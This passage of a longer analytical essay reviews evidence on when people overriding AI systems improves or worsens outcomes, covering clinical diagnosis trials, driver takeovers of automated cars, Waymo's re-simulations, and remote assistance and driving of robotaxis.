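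The real doctors' performance depends just as heavily on the assumption about extra bleeding. If extra bleeding is unrelated to how much a patient benefits, none of the doctors did better than the score. If it is proportional to underlying risk, more than 90 percent of them did better, and strictly following the score could be worse than treating patients at random. The trials were too small to show which assumption is closer to the truth, and trials of this kind usually leave out the highest-risk patients.

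Chan reports in an abstract of *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* that ranking patients by doctors' pooled judgement does better than strictly following the known guidelines, when each policy is scored by its result under the less favourable assumption. This supports doctors' collective judgement, but an individual doctor could still depart from the guideline for bad reasons.

### Diagnosis by radiologists and language models

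In diagnosis, researchers can give the doctor and the agent the same case and compare both with a known answer. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023), radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the history, which the AI lacked, did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct such mistakes, either the radiologist or the AI alone should handle most cases.

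Trials with language models have found a similar gap. The table compares three in which doctors diagnosed written cases.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024) | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Everett and colleagues (2025) | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that access to the model made no significant difference to the doctors' scores, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The scores covered reasoning and proposed next steps as well as the diagnosis.

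Some of the doctors may never have seen a correct answer to override. A doctor who asks a model one narrow question about a case won't see the diagnosis it would have given after reading the whole case. The patient loses as much as if the doctor had overridden that diagnosis, but a rule against overriding wouldn't prevent the loss.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, largely removed this problem by having 70 doctors paste the full text of each case into a customised GPT-4. They used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial. Doctors who saw the model's opinion before forming their own averaged 85 percent. Those who answered first, then pasted in their answers and received a comparison of the two opinions, averaged 82 percent.

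The model alone scored 87 percent according to the paper's results section and 90 percent according to its abstract, based on only 30 responses. Neither group of assisted doctors scored significantly lower. In the earlier trial, doctors with the model scored about 14 points below the model alone. Much of that gap therefore probably came from answers the doctors never obtained. The customised model's commentary on points of disagreement may also have helped.

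Judging by the transcripts, a correct answer could also be lost when the model received the case and the doctor's opinion together. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case before considering the opinion, but its supposedly independent analysis seems to have leaned towards the doctor's. A doctor who then accepted the model's advice would partly have been accepting their own opinion.

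Rejection explains the loss much better in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026). In this trial, 97 doctors, three quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult cases without a list of answers to choose from. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors in the AI group answered, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answer. They didn't have to ask the model anything, so poor questions can't explain the result.

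The AI's suggestion was right in 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong. Doctors corrected their answer in 85 of these and stayed wrong in the other 93. Those 93 were about a third of answers in the AI group, more than enough to account for the 20-point gap between the assisted doctors and GPT-5 alone. Automation bias was rare. Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion.

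Doctors in the AI group were right only 25 percent of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion, compared with 37 percent for doctors who had no AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, or the difference may have been chance. The AI group's final 20-point lead over the group without AI is therefore a better estimate of the benefit than the 32-point improvement within the AI group.

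### Cases that arrive already written up

In all three language-model trials, somebody had already questioned and examined the patient, ordered tests and written down the results, so the score for the AI alone depends partly on work that a doctor would normally do. Bentegeac and colleagues acknowledge that a written case also presents selected information around a single diagnosis, while real records are fragmented and full of irrelevant detail. The AI may be better at the last step of diagnosis without being better at the whole job.

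Some evidence supports this objection. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, which found that the models outperformed people in only 33 percent of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians were more experienced. Many of the models it covered were probably weaker than current ones, but that alone wouldn't explain why they did worse on more realistic tasks.

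*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a more recent trial in which doctors had to gather the facts themselves. Thirteen Spanish family doctors questioned simulated patients by voice in 260 consultations. A language model played the patient and revealed symptoms and examination findings only when the doctor asked. In a random selection of consultations, another language model listened to the conversation and showed the doctor possible diagnoses and further questions to ask.

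The doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three 62 percent of the time without the assistant and 75 percent with it. So AI advice helps even when nobody has written up the case. But the assistant had only the information that the doctors' questions brought out, so its own diagnoses depended partly on their questioning.

The doctors may also have shown automation bias. When the assistant's leading suggestions were wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched one of them 56 percent of the time if the doctor could see them and 39 percent if not, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison probably favors the assistant somewhat, because unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the assistant.

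The objection is a good reason to doubt that an AI could replace the doctor who sees the patient. It is a weaker defence of the doctors who rejected correct suggestions in the nephrology trial, because they saw no patient and so had no information that the AI lacked. In a clinic they would have such information, as the radiologists did when they saw the clinical history, and more of their overrides would presumably be right.

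Records from real consultations don't yet show how often clinicians are right to depart from an AI's suggestions. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026) describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see an AI's list of possible diagnoses. They chose its top suggestion 61 percent of the time and something outside the list 16 percent of the time. But the clinician's choice was also the final diagnosis on record, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Measuring accuracy would require an independent diagnosis for each patient, for example from later tests.

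## Takeovers by a person in the driving seat

When a driver overrides a car, the handover itself reduces performance, because the driver has only a few seconds to act while the car keeps moving. Rejecting an AI's diagnosis involves no such loss, since a doctor can usually reread the suggestion first.

### From noticing to steady control

A takeover starts when the driver notices a warning from the car or a hazard on the road. The driver looks up, works out what is happening, decides what to do, and moves their hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals. They then start to steer or brake, and take longer still to settle into a steady speed and lane position. The stages overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is happening.

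Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input, which is also how Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) define it in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. In practice, that input is usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. They cite evidence that the time people need to get their hands and feet in place hardly differs between situations, so most of the variation in takeover time probably comes from understanding the scene and deciding what to do.

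*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), has the largest set of timings. It covers 129 studies, nearly all in simulators, which reported 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. Those averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so those drivers probably took longer because they had no need to hurry.

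| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Reading or watching something, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Warning by sound instead of by sight only | −1.41 s |

The 520 averages have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but this understates how much drivers differ, because each average covers a group of drivers. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers talking on the phone in heavy traffic averaged 3.66 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds within that group. The distribution also has a long tail of slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash.

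Takeovers seem to be faster in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from a study of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. They attribute the faster time to a difference between simulators and real cars, but the people in those cars were presumably test drivers whose job was to watch the road.

Even a very good driver loses time when taking over from the car. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h warns of an obstacle 233 metres ahead. That gives the driver seven seconds, the warning time researchers use most often. If the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes, the later the driver starts, the harder they must brake to stop in time.

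| Driver starts braking after | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 200 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 2.72 seconds | 143 m | 3.9 m/s² |
| 5 seconds | 67 m | 8.3 m/s² |

The last figure is close to the maximum braking of an ordinary car on a dry road. The driver's skill is the same in every row. A driver who has just looked up may also know less about the surrounding traffic than one who has been driving all along, and drivers who are short of time tend to overreact.

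A car can reduce the performance lost in a handover by slowing down when it issues the warning, or by warning earlier. Recommendations from the experiments in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommended warning time exceeded the takeover time by six seconds, more than twice the takeover time itself. But drivers may ignore a very early warning because it can seem like a false alarm.

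### Who starts the takeover

Drivers risk overriding a more capable agent mainly when they take over without being prompted, because the car would otherwise have kept driving, perhaps safely. When the car prompts the takeover, it has usually reached the limit of what it can do, so the driver isn't replacing a better action with a worse one.

People seem to start most takeovers themselves, at least in test vehicles. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, analysed 159,840 disengagements that companies had reported in California. A disengagement is any time automated driving switches off, whether the person or the system causes it. People started about three-quarters of them, according to de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* Yet 93 percent of the takeover times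 in the 2019 meta-analysis followed a request from the car.

De Winter and colleagues think that much of this research is unrealistic. They argue that a car which can reliably detect an obstacle 233 metres away should also be able to brake for it. In crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, the system failed to detect the hazard and gave no warning. They also note that the experiments lasted an average of 51 minutes, so few participants had time to become drowsy.

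They take the three-quarters figure to show that test drivers step in before the automation has recognised a problem. That must be true of some takeovers. But the figure would be the same if many drivers had stepped in when there was no problem, because a report that the driver took over doesn't show what the car was about to do.

Ordinary owners describe both kinds of case. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance systems, recruited mostly from online Tesla communities. Some had taken over because the car ran red lights or steered towards traffic in the next lane. Others were in a hurry, felt embarrassed by the car's driving or simply enjoyed driving. Some took over to avoid a possible collision before the car could respond, because they trusted their own skill more than the car's. These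 drivers never found out whether the car would have coped, and we can't determine that from the interviews.

### Waymo's simulations of what would have happened

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has studied takeovers by re-simulating them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator in the driving seat, and 65,000 miles with nobody in that seat, up to September 2020.

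For each disengagement, the researchers gave the recorded sensor data to the version of the driving software that the car was running at the time and simulated what the car would have done over the next few seconds. Newer software had already benefited from lessons learned in these events, so using it would have made the 2019 cars look safer than they were.

Next, Waymo checked whether the simulated car's path crossed anyone else's recorded path. A crossing doesn't always mean there would have been a collision. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the recorded vehicle behind drives through it, because its real driver never had a reason to brake. In such cases Waymo replaced the recording with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, and counted a contact only if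 the two vehicles still touched.

The cars had 20 real contacts, and the simulations produced another 27 that the operators had avoided by taking over. Two of the real contacts happened after a takeover and were somewhat worse when simulated without it. The paper classes these two as simulated, so it reports 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. Takeovers therefore prevented 27 of the 47 contacts (57 percent) and softened two more, for a total of 29 (62 percent).

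In simulation, more than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no contact. The other 29 did, so there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Almost no takeover prevented a collision, but takeovers still cut the number of contacts by more than half.

It would be unfair to call the other 29,000 takeovers mistakes, because Schwall and colleagues say that only a tiny fraction of disengagements had anything to do with safety. An operator who speeds up again after the car slows for no reason saves a few seconds, but a simulation that counts only contacts doesn't measure that benefit. The paper doesn't report how many takeovers operators made for safety reasons, so we can't judge from it how well they recognised danger.

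The prevented contacts also varied in severity. Of the 47 contacts, 30 were too minor for anyone to expect an injury, and in two of the simulated ones a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into a stationary car. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag, and takeovers prevented or softened five of those. In one, a vehicle came towards the Waymo car at night on the wrong side of the road. The software would have braked to a stop in its lane, and the other vehicle would have hit the car at 29 mph.

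The result depends on how accurately Waymo's models simulate other people's behaviour. In the wrong-way case, the researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. In the other simulations, each modelled driver had only one possible response, although real drivers vary. Some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and some simulated near misses could have been collisions if the other driver had been distracted. Waymo's operators also had good driving records and special training, and the company monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues warn against expecting the same performance from drivers in general.

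### Could the study have detected a collision that a takeover caused?

Re-simulation can detect such a collision, because there would be a real contact after the takeover and none in the simulation. But the published totals don't separate it from other contacts. It would be one of the 18 "actual" contacts, which include those in which somebody ran into a Waymo car waiting at a junction. The paper doesn't report whether any of the 18 was of this kind.

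Takeovers caused at most 17 of the 20 real contacts, since one happened with no operator in the car and takeovers made two others milder. Even if they caused all 17, they would have prevented ten more contacts than they caused. The true number is probably far below 17, because in most of these cases another vehicle hit the back of a Waymo car that was stopped, slowing gradually or moving steadily. If the simulations are roughly right, takeovers reduced the number of contacts in 2019.

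Waymo has described one collision that a takeover seems to have caused. In October 2018 one of its cars was travelling at 21 mph in the middle lane of a road in Mountain View, California, when a car on the left began to move into its lane. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution", according to the accident report quoted in Government Technology's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault*, and moved right. The Waymo car collided with a motorcycle that was overtaking on that side at 28 mph, and the motorcyclist was injured.

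Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) reports that the company's system had been tracking the motorcycle as well as the car, and that in simulation it slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and hit neither. Waymo had an obvious interest in that finding, but the account is plausible because the driver was watching the car on the left while the system had sensors facing in every direction. The driver was right about the danger but chose a worse response than the agent would have.

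### Why the 2019 result may no longer hold

Waymo's system has improved a great deal since then. Waymo (2022) reported that it matched or outperformed a model of an alert, unimpaired human driver in simulated collision tests. In the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026).

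We can't tell from those miles what takeovers would do now, because nobody was in the driving seat (though remote staff could advise the cars). But they suggest that a person there would have far fewer errors to catch, but could still make mistakes like the one in Mountain View. In 2019 takeovers prevented about 4.4 contacts per million miles. Suppose they also caused 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, for a net benefit of 3.9. If takeovers were now needed a tenth as often and the operators were no different, they would prevent 0.44 contacts per million miles and cause 0.5, so the cars would be slightly safer without takeovers.

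A person might still help in situations that the system handles badly. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). According to Fortune, several cars had driven into a construction closure. An operator could have helped there, because most drivers would recognise a closed road.

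### Decisions with more and less time

The driver in Mountain View had to decide almost at once, and Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how time pressure affects such decisions. Participants watched a simulated drive on a monitor until a voice told them the car's proposed response to a situation, such as whether to avoid oncoming traffic at a junction. They also heard how often the car's judgments were correct. They then chose what to do by pressing one of two keys, and never had to steer or brake.

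To score the choices, the researchers had 315 other people rate each outcome from −10 to 10. In the junction task, avoiding traffic scored 5.57 when the traffic was dangerous and 0.25 when it was not. Carrying on scored −3.96 when the traffic was dangerous and 2.77 when it was not.

By these ratings, when the car advises carrying on, a cautious override is worthwhile if the car is right less than 79 percent of the time. If it is right 90 percent of the time, following it is worth 0.9 × 2.77 − 0.1 × 3.96, or about 2.1 points, while avoiding the traffic is worth only 0.8. If it is right 60 percent of the time, following it is worth 0.1 and avoiding the traffic is worth 2.4. So a driver with no other information should override a car that advises taking the risk even if it is right 70 percent of the time.

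With unlimited time, 54 participants took an average of 3.5 seconds and scored 15 percent below the best possible result. Another 54, who had a time limit, fell short by 24 percent with 2.5 seconds, 38 percent with 1.5 seconds and 49 percent with half a second. These results show a gradual decline rather than a threshold. The paper describes decisions as rational above 3.5 seconds, but the researchers didn't test a 3.5-second limit, and that figure was only the average time people took without one.

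People in a hurry also chose the cautious option more often when deciding whether to overtake and which route to take. At the junction they followed the car's advice more often. This is hard to reconcile with their lower scores, because they had been told to expect 90 percent accuracy, and at that accuracy following the advice was the better choice. The experiment is stronger evidence that rushed decisions get worse than of how they get worse.

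A real takeover would leave less time for the decision, because the driver also has to look up and move their hands and feet. But real drivers can see things the car has missed. Participants had little information beyond the car's advice and its stated accuracy, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people use what they see.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026 a driver in Katy, Texas, overrode a Tesla's automated driving shortly before a fatal crash. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, describes the crash in a preliminary notice, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The driver was alone in a Model 3 and had engaged Full Self Driving (Supervised), which can steer, accelerate and brake but leaves the driver fully responsible. The car was on a residential street that had a 30 mph limit and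 ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right.

According to data from the car, the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car went straight through the junction at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing someone inside. The driver had minor injuries. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

As of 15 July 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. It did not say in its notice why the driver pressed the pedal or what the system would have done otherwise. The car might have slowed down and turned right, but working out the effect of this override would require re-simulating the approach to the junction without the pedal press. Even then, one crash couldn't show how often drivers make things worse by overriding the system.

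The crash does show that a driver can override the car's control of speed without touching the steering wheel. Pressing the accelerator takes effect at once, and at full throttle the car can reach high speed on a residential street within a few seconds.

### What disengagement counts leave out

For years the best-known public figures on takeovers came from the disengagement reports that companies testing automated cars had to file in California. People often treated a low disengagement rate as a sign of a safe car. Rates varied enormously between companies. In an early set of reports, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Google and 980 for Mercedes-Benz.

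Disengagement counts depend partly on how a disengagement is defined. California asked companies to report one only if the technology had failed or the driver had to take over for safety. Critics said this left companies room to withhold information, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. In 2019 Waymo reported 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles in the state, or one every 13,182 miles, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness*. Around Phoenix that year, Waymo counted every disengagement and found at least one every 210 miles. Most of that sixtyfold gap probably comes from the difference in which disengagements were counted, though the roads also differed.

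Companies can also lower their rate by testing on easier roads, an incentive Fenwick criticises in *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road*. An inattentive test driver lowers it too, because errors that nobody catches aren't counted.

Even an accurate count of takeovers would not measure how much overriding harms performance. The count would be 100 whether 90 of the takeovers were necessary and 10 were needless, or the reverse.

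In April 2026 California's DMV updated its rules. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls the update the most significant since 2018, when the state first permitted driverless testing. The new rules expand reporting on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Collisions per mile are a much better guide to safety than disengagements per mile. But if a driver takes over and then crashes, a collision report can't show whether the car would have crashed without the takeover. Finding out still requires a re-simulation like Waymo's, with any collisions that followed a takeover listed separately.

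## Remote staff who advise or drive robotaxis

Remote staff help robotaxis that have nobody in the driving seat, watching through the cars' cameras from an office that may be thousands of miles away. In remote assistance, a person answers a query the car sends or suggests a path, and the car does the driving. In remote driving, the person takes over the steering, acceleration and braking.

The line between advising and driving is blurred. Seven companies described their rules in letters to the US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, lets staff only advise, and a truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Motional's staff can approve the car's plan or propose another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. Tesla's staff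 can also move a car a short distance forwards or backwards.

Waymo says its car is always in charge of the driving. Koopman objects in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being in charge of a task is not the same as performing all of it. That seems right, since someone who suggests a path around a lorry has done part of a driver's job, even if the car turns the wheel. The harm a bad suggestion can do depends mostly on what the car can check for itself before acting on it.

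### What a remote person lacks

Remote staff see only what the cameras send, a fraction of a second late and sometimes in poor quality. They also can't feel the car move. At Vay, a company whose staff drive cars remotely in Las Vegas, the driver has a steering wheel that pushes back, three screens, and a headset that plays the sound of the street. But when the driver brakes, they see the deceleration as a number on a screen instead of feeling it.

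The delay matters far more for driving than for advice. At Motional, pictures take about 300 milliseconds to reach the remote worker, and instructions take 80 milliseconds to return. Motional's staff don't drive its cars, but if they did, a car would travel about six metres at 35 mph, or 1.7 metres at 10 mph, during those delays, not counting the worker's reaction time.

A remote adviser takes seconds to read and answer a question, and the car stays in control in the meantime, so an extra tenth of a second of network delay makes little difference. The greater risk is that the adviser misjudges an unfamiliar scene because they have only just started looking at it.

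### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus and then drove past it after a remote worker gave a wrong answer. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which doesn't yet give a probable cause.

Shortly before eight in the morning, the bus was picking up children on a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

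The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

It is uncertain what the car would have done without the answer, so this may not be as clear a case of a person spoiling a correct decision as it looks. The car might have waited until the bus retracted its stop arms, or it might have decided for itself that the way was clear, since Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone replies. Waymo could find out by re-simulating the event without the "No".

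Other Waymo cars had often made the same mistake. Austin's school district has counted at least 19 violations by Waymo cars around school buses, and a television investigation found at least six in Atlanta, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, but the violations continued, including another in Austin two days after the one on 12 January. The car was right to stop that morning, but Waymo's record doesn't show that its system was generally better than a person at recognising a stopped school bus.

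Human drivers don't reliably stop for school buses either. School Bus Fleet cites a survey estimate of 39.3 million illegal passes in a year. To compare human drivers with robotaxis, we would need to know how many stopped buses each encountered.

One wrong answer is also weak evidence of whether asking people helps. Suppose Waymo's cars sent 1,000 questions of this kind, and their own best guesses would have been right 800 times. Remote workers who answered 980 correctly would prevent far more mistakes than they caused, but they would still give 20 wrong answers like the one in Austin.

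But a needless wait behind a bus delays the car by perhaps a minute, while passing a bus that is loading could kill a child. If we treat the illegal pass as 1,000 times as bad as the wait, a "No" that sends a stopped car on its way has to be right more than 99.9 percent of the time to do more good than harm.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. The Senate inquiry's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), argues that the Austin event casts doubt on this. The assurance is more believable when a worker suggests a path, because the car's sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. In Austin, the worker supplied a fact that the car had requested because it could not determine it confidently. The road ahead may well have been clear, and a check for obstacles would not have caught the error.

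The worker's error seems unlikely to have come from lacking a US driving licence or seeing outdated pictures, two possibilities the Senate report also raises. The worker was in Michigan, and the Waymo staff without US licences work in the Philippines. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres, which is far too short to explain the error because the bus had its stop arms out throughout.

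### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Tesla lets remote staff drive its robotaxis as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Until May 2026, Tesla withheld the descriptions in its crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes three crashes that happened while remote staff were driving.

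| Date and place | Why the car needed help | What the remote driver hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | It would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | An employee in the car asked for help with navigation | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | It had stopped on a dead-end road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

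The first two cars had a Tesla safety monitor aboard but no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The Houston crash caused minor damage and no injuries.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, reported in October that two later filings brought the total to five. Lambert adds that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. That is true but uninformative, because the data consist of crash reports, which leave out takeovers that ended without a crash.

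Tesla does not publish the number of remote takeovers, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate. Five crashes in 100 takeovers would be a very poor record, but five in 10,000 would be only one crash per 2,000 takeovers. The cars usually hit something stationary at walking or jogging pace.

The blogger Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025. The five with a remote person driving make up about 12 percent of these. Remote driving is slow and supposedly rare, so it must account for a much smaller share of the miles. It is therefore probably much more likely per mile to end in a crash than Tesla's automated driving. But remote drivers get the most awkward miles, such as the grassy slope in Houston, and the automated system might have done no better there.

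In four of the five crashes, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over. Without remote driving, those four cars would have stayed where they were, at least until an employee arrived to move them. Tesla's description of the fifth crash doesn't explain why the car needed help.

A stationary car can do harm too. School Bus Fleet reports that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections during a blackout in San Francisco and blocked emergency vehicles. It also reports that a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a Waymo. In such cases, clearing the road would be worth the risk of a dented bumper. On a dead-end street in Houston, waiting for somebody to come and drive the car out would probably have inconvenienced few people.

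The reports can also mislead analysts who use only the coded fields into blaming the automated system for a person's mistakes. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported all five crashes with the system "verified engaged", and in two of them the driver-type field didn't mention a remote driver.

Motorhead found that none of more than 2,700 reports by Waymo and Zoox described a remote person driving at the time of a crash. We would expect this, since neither company says it uses remote driving on public roads. The finding doesn't rule out that remote advice has contributed to a crash.

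### How remote drivers learn

Driving a car remotely takes practice, even for people who already drive. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) followed 25 of Vay's remote drivers over 14,292 km of public roads in Las Vegas. All had held a driving licence for at least two years and had completed Vay's training course. A safety driver sat in each car and took over if the remote driver made a mistake. Hans works for Vay.

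The safety drivers intervened 183 times because of remote drivers' errors, or once every 78 km. Hans and Adamy left out interventions caused by technical faults or other people's bad driving. The rate fell steeply over a remote driver's first 400 km and then levelled off. The table shows the average distance between interventions for each of the three most common kinds, calculated from the paper's percentages and distances.

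| Reason for the intervention | First 200 km of experience | From 200 to 800 km |
|---|---|---|
| Reacted too late to other road users or obstacles | 84 km | 508 km |
| Left the lane | 122 km | 1,451 km |
| Braked too late for a sign or traffic light | 153 km | 1,270 km |

In 25 of the 27 late-braking cases during their first 200 km, the new drivers had seen the sign or light and called it out, but still didn't brake well enough. Hans and Adamy think the lack of physical feedback may be the cause. More experienced drivers needed fewer interventions even though they drove faster, averaging 14 mph instead of 11.

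Some of the improvement may have causes other than learning. The figures for the first 200 km cover all 25 drivers, but those beyond 500 km cover only 16. If the weaker drivers left early, the average would have improved even if nobody got better. The safety drivers may also have grown more relaxed about people they had come to trust. Hans and Adamy acknowledge that they can't tell whether the errors would have led to danger if nobody had intervened.

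The study measures how people learn to use the remote controls. It doesn't compare them with an automated car, or with the same people driving from inside the vehicle, so it can't show whether a remote takeover would improve on an agent's driving. It also covers only dry roads in daylight with speed limits of up to 35 mph.

Still, it is relevant to Tesla's use of remote driving as a last resort. About 61 percent of the late reactions to other road users and obstacles happened below 6 mph, often at junctions. A low speed limit makes crashes less serious, but it doesn't make remote driving easy. People who drive remotely only to free stuck cars also get very little practice on the job. If each rescue covered 50 metres, a driver would need 8,000 rescues to reach 400 km. Tesla's staff would have to learn the skill in training, which Tesla says includes classroom work, time behind the wheel and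 simulated cases.

### What the companies told the Senate

Markey wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026. The table combines their letters with what they later told the senator's staff.

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
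| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from a 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |

With one exception, Waymo's remote staff only advise the car, which can reject their suggestions. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained worker can use a tool to move it onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said in its letter of 17 February that nobody had ever used the tool outside training.

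The inquiry criticised Waymo for employing about half of its remote staff in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. Waymo replied that it trains them in local road rules and keeps the most complex work in the United States. The Senate report also objects to the longer communication delay from abroad, citing research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But these workers don't drive the cars, and the report acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous. Unfamiliarity with American roads seems the more serious concern, because advisers mainly interpret the scene.

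The inquiry's most important finding is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. It also declined to describe any incidents in which remote assistance had played a part, although the one in Austin had happened five weeks earlier. Motional said it had had no such crash or near miss.

Waymo's letter gives enough information to calculate an upper limit on how many answers remote workers give per mile. About 70 remote workers were on duty at any time, for cars that drove more than 4 million miles a week. That is at most about 11 seconds of a worker's time per mile, enough for one short answer. The real number of answers is presumably much lower, since some of those workers handle collisions and towing and others are waiting for a question.

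Like disengagement counts, even the exact number would not show whether the answers helped. School Bus Fleet reports that Markey has urged NHTSA to investigate and is preparing legislation to regulate remote operations.

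## Robots controlled jointly by a person and an agent

In shared autonomy, a person and an agent control a robot together, whereas a remote driver who takes over a robotaxi controls it alone. The main purpose of shared autonomy is to let people operate machines that are hard to control by hand, such as drones and the robot arms that some people with paralysis use to eat.

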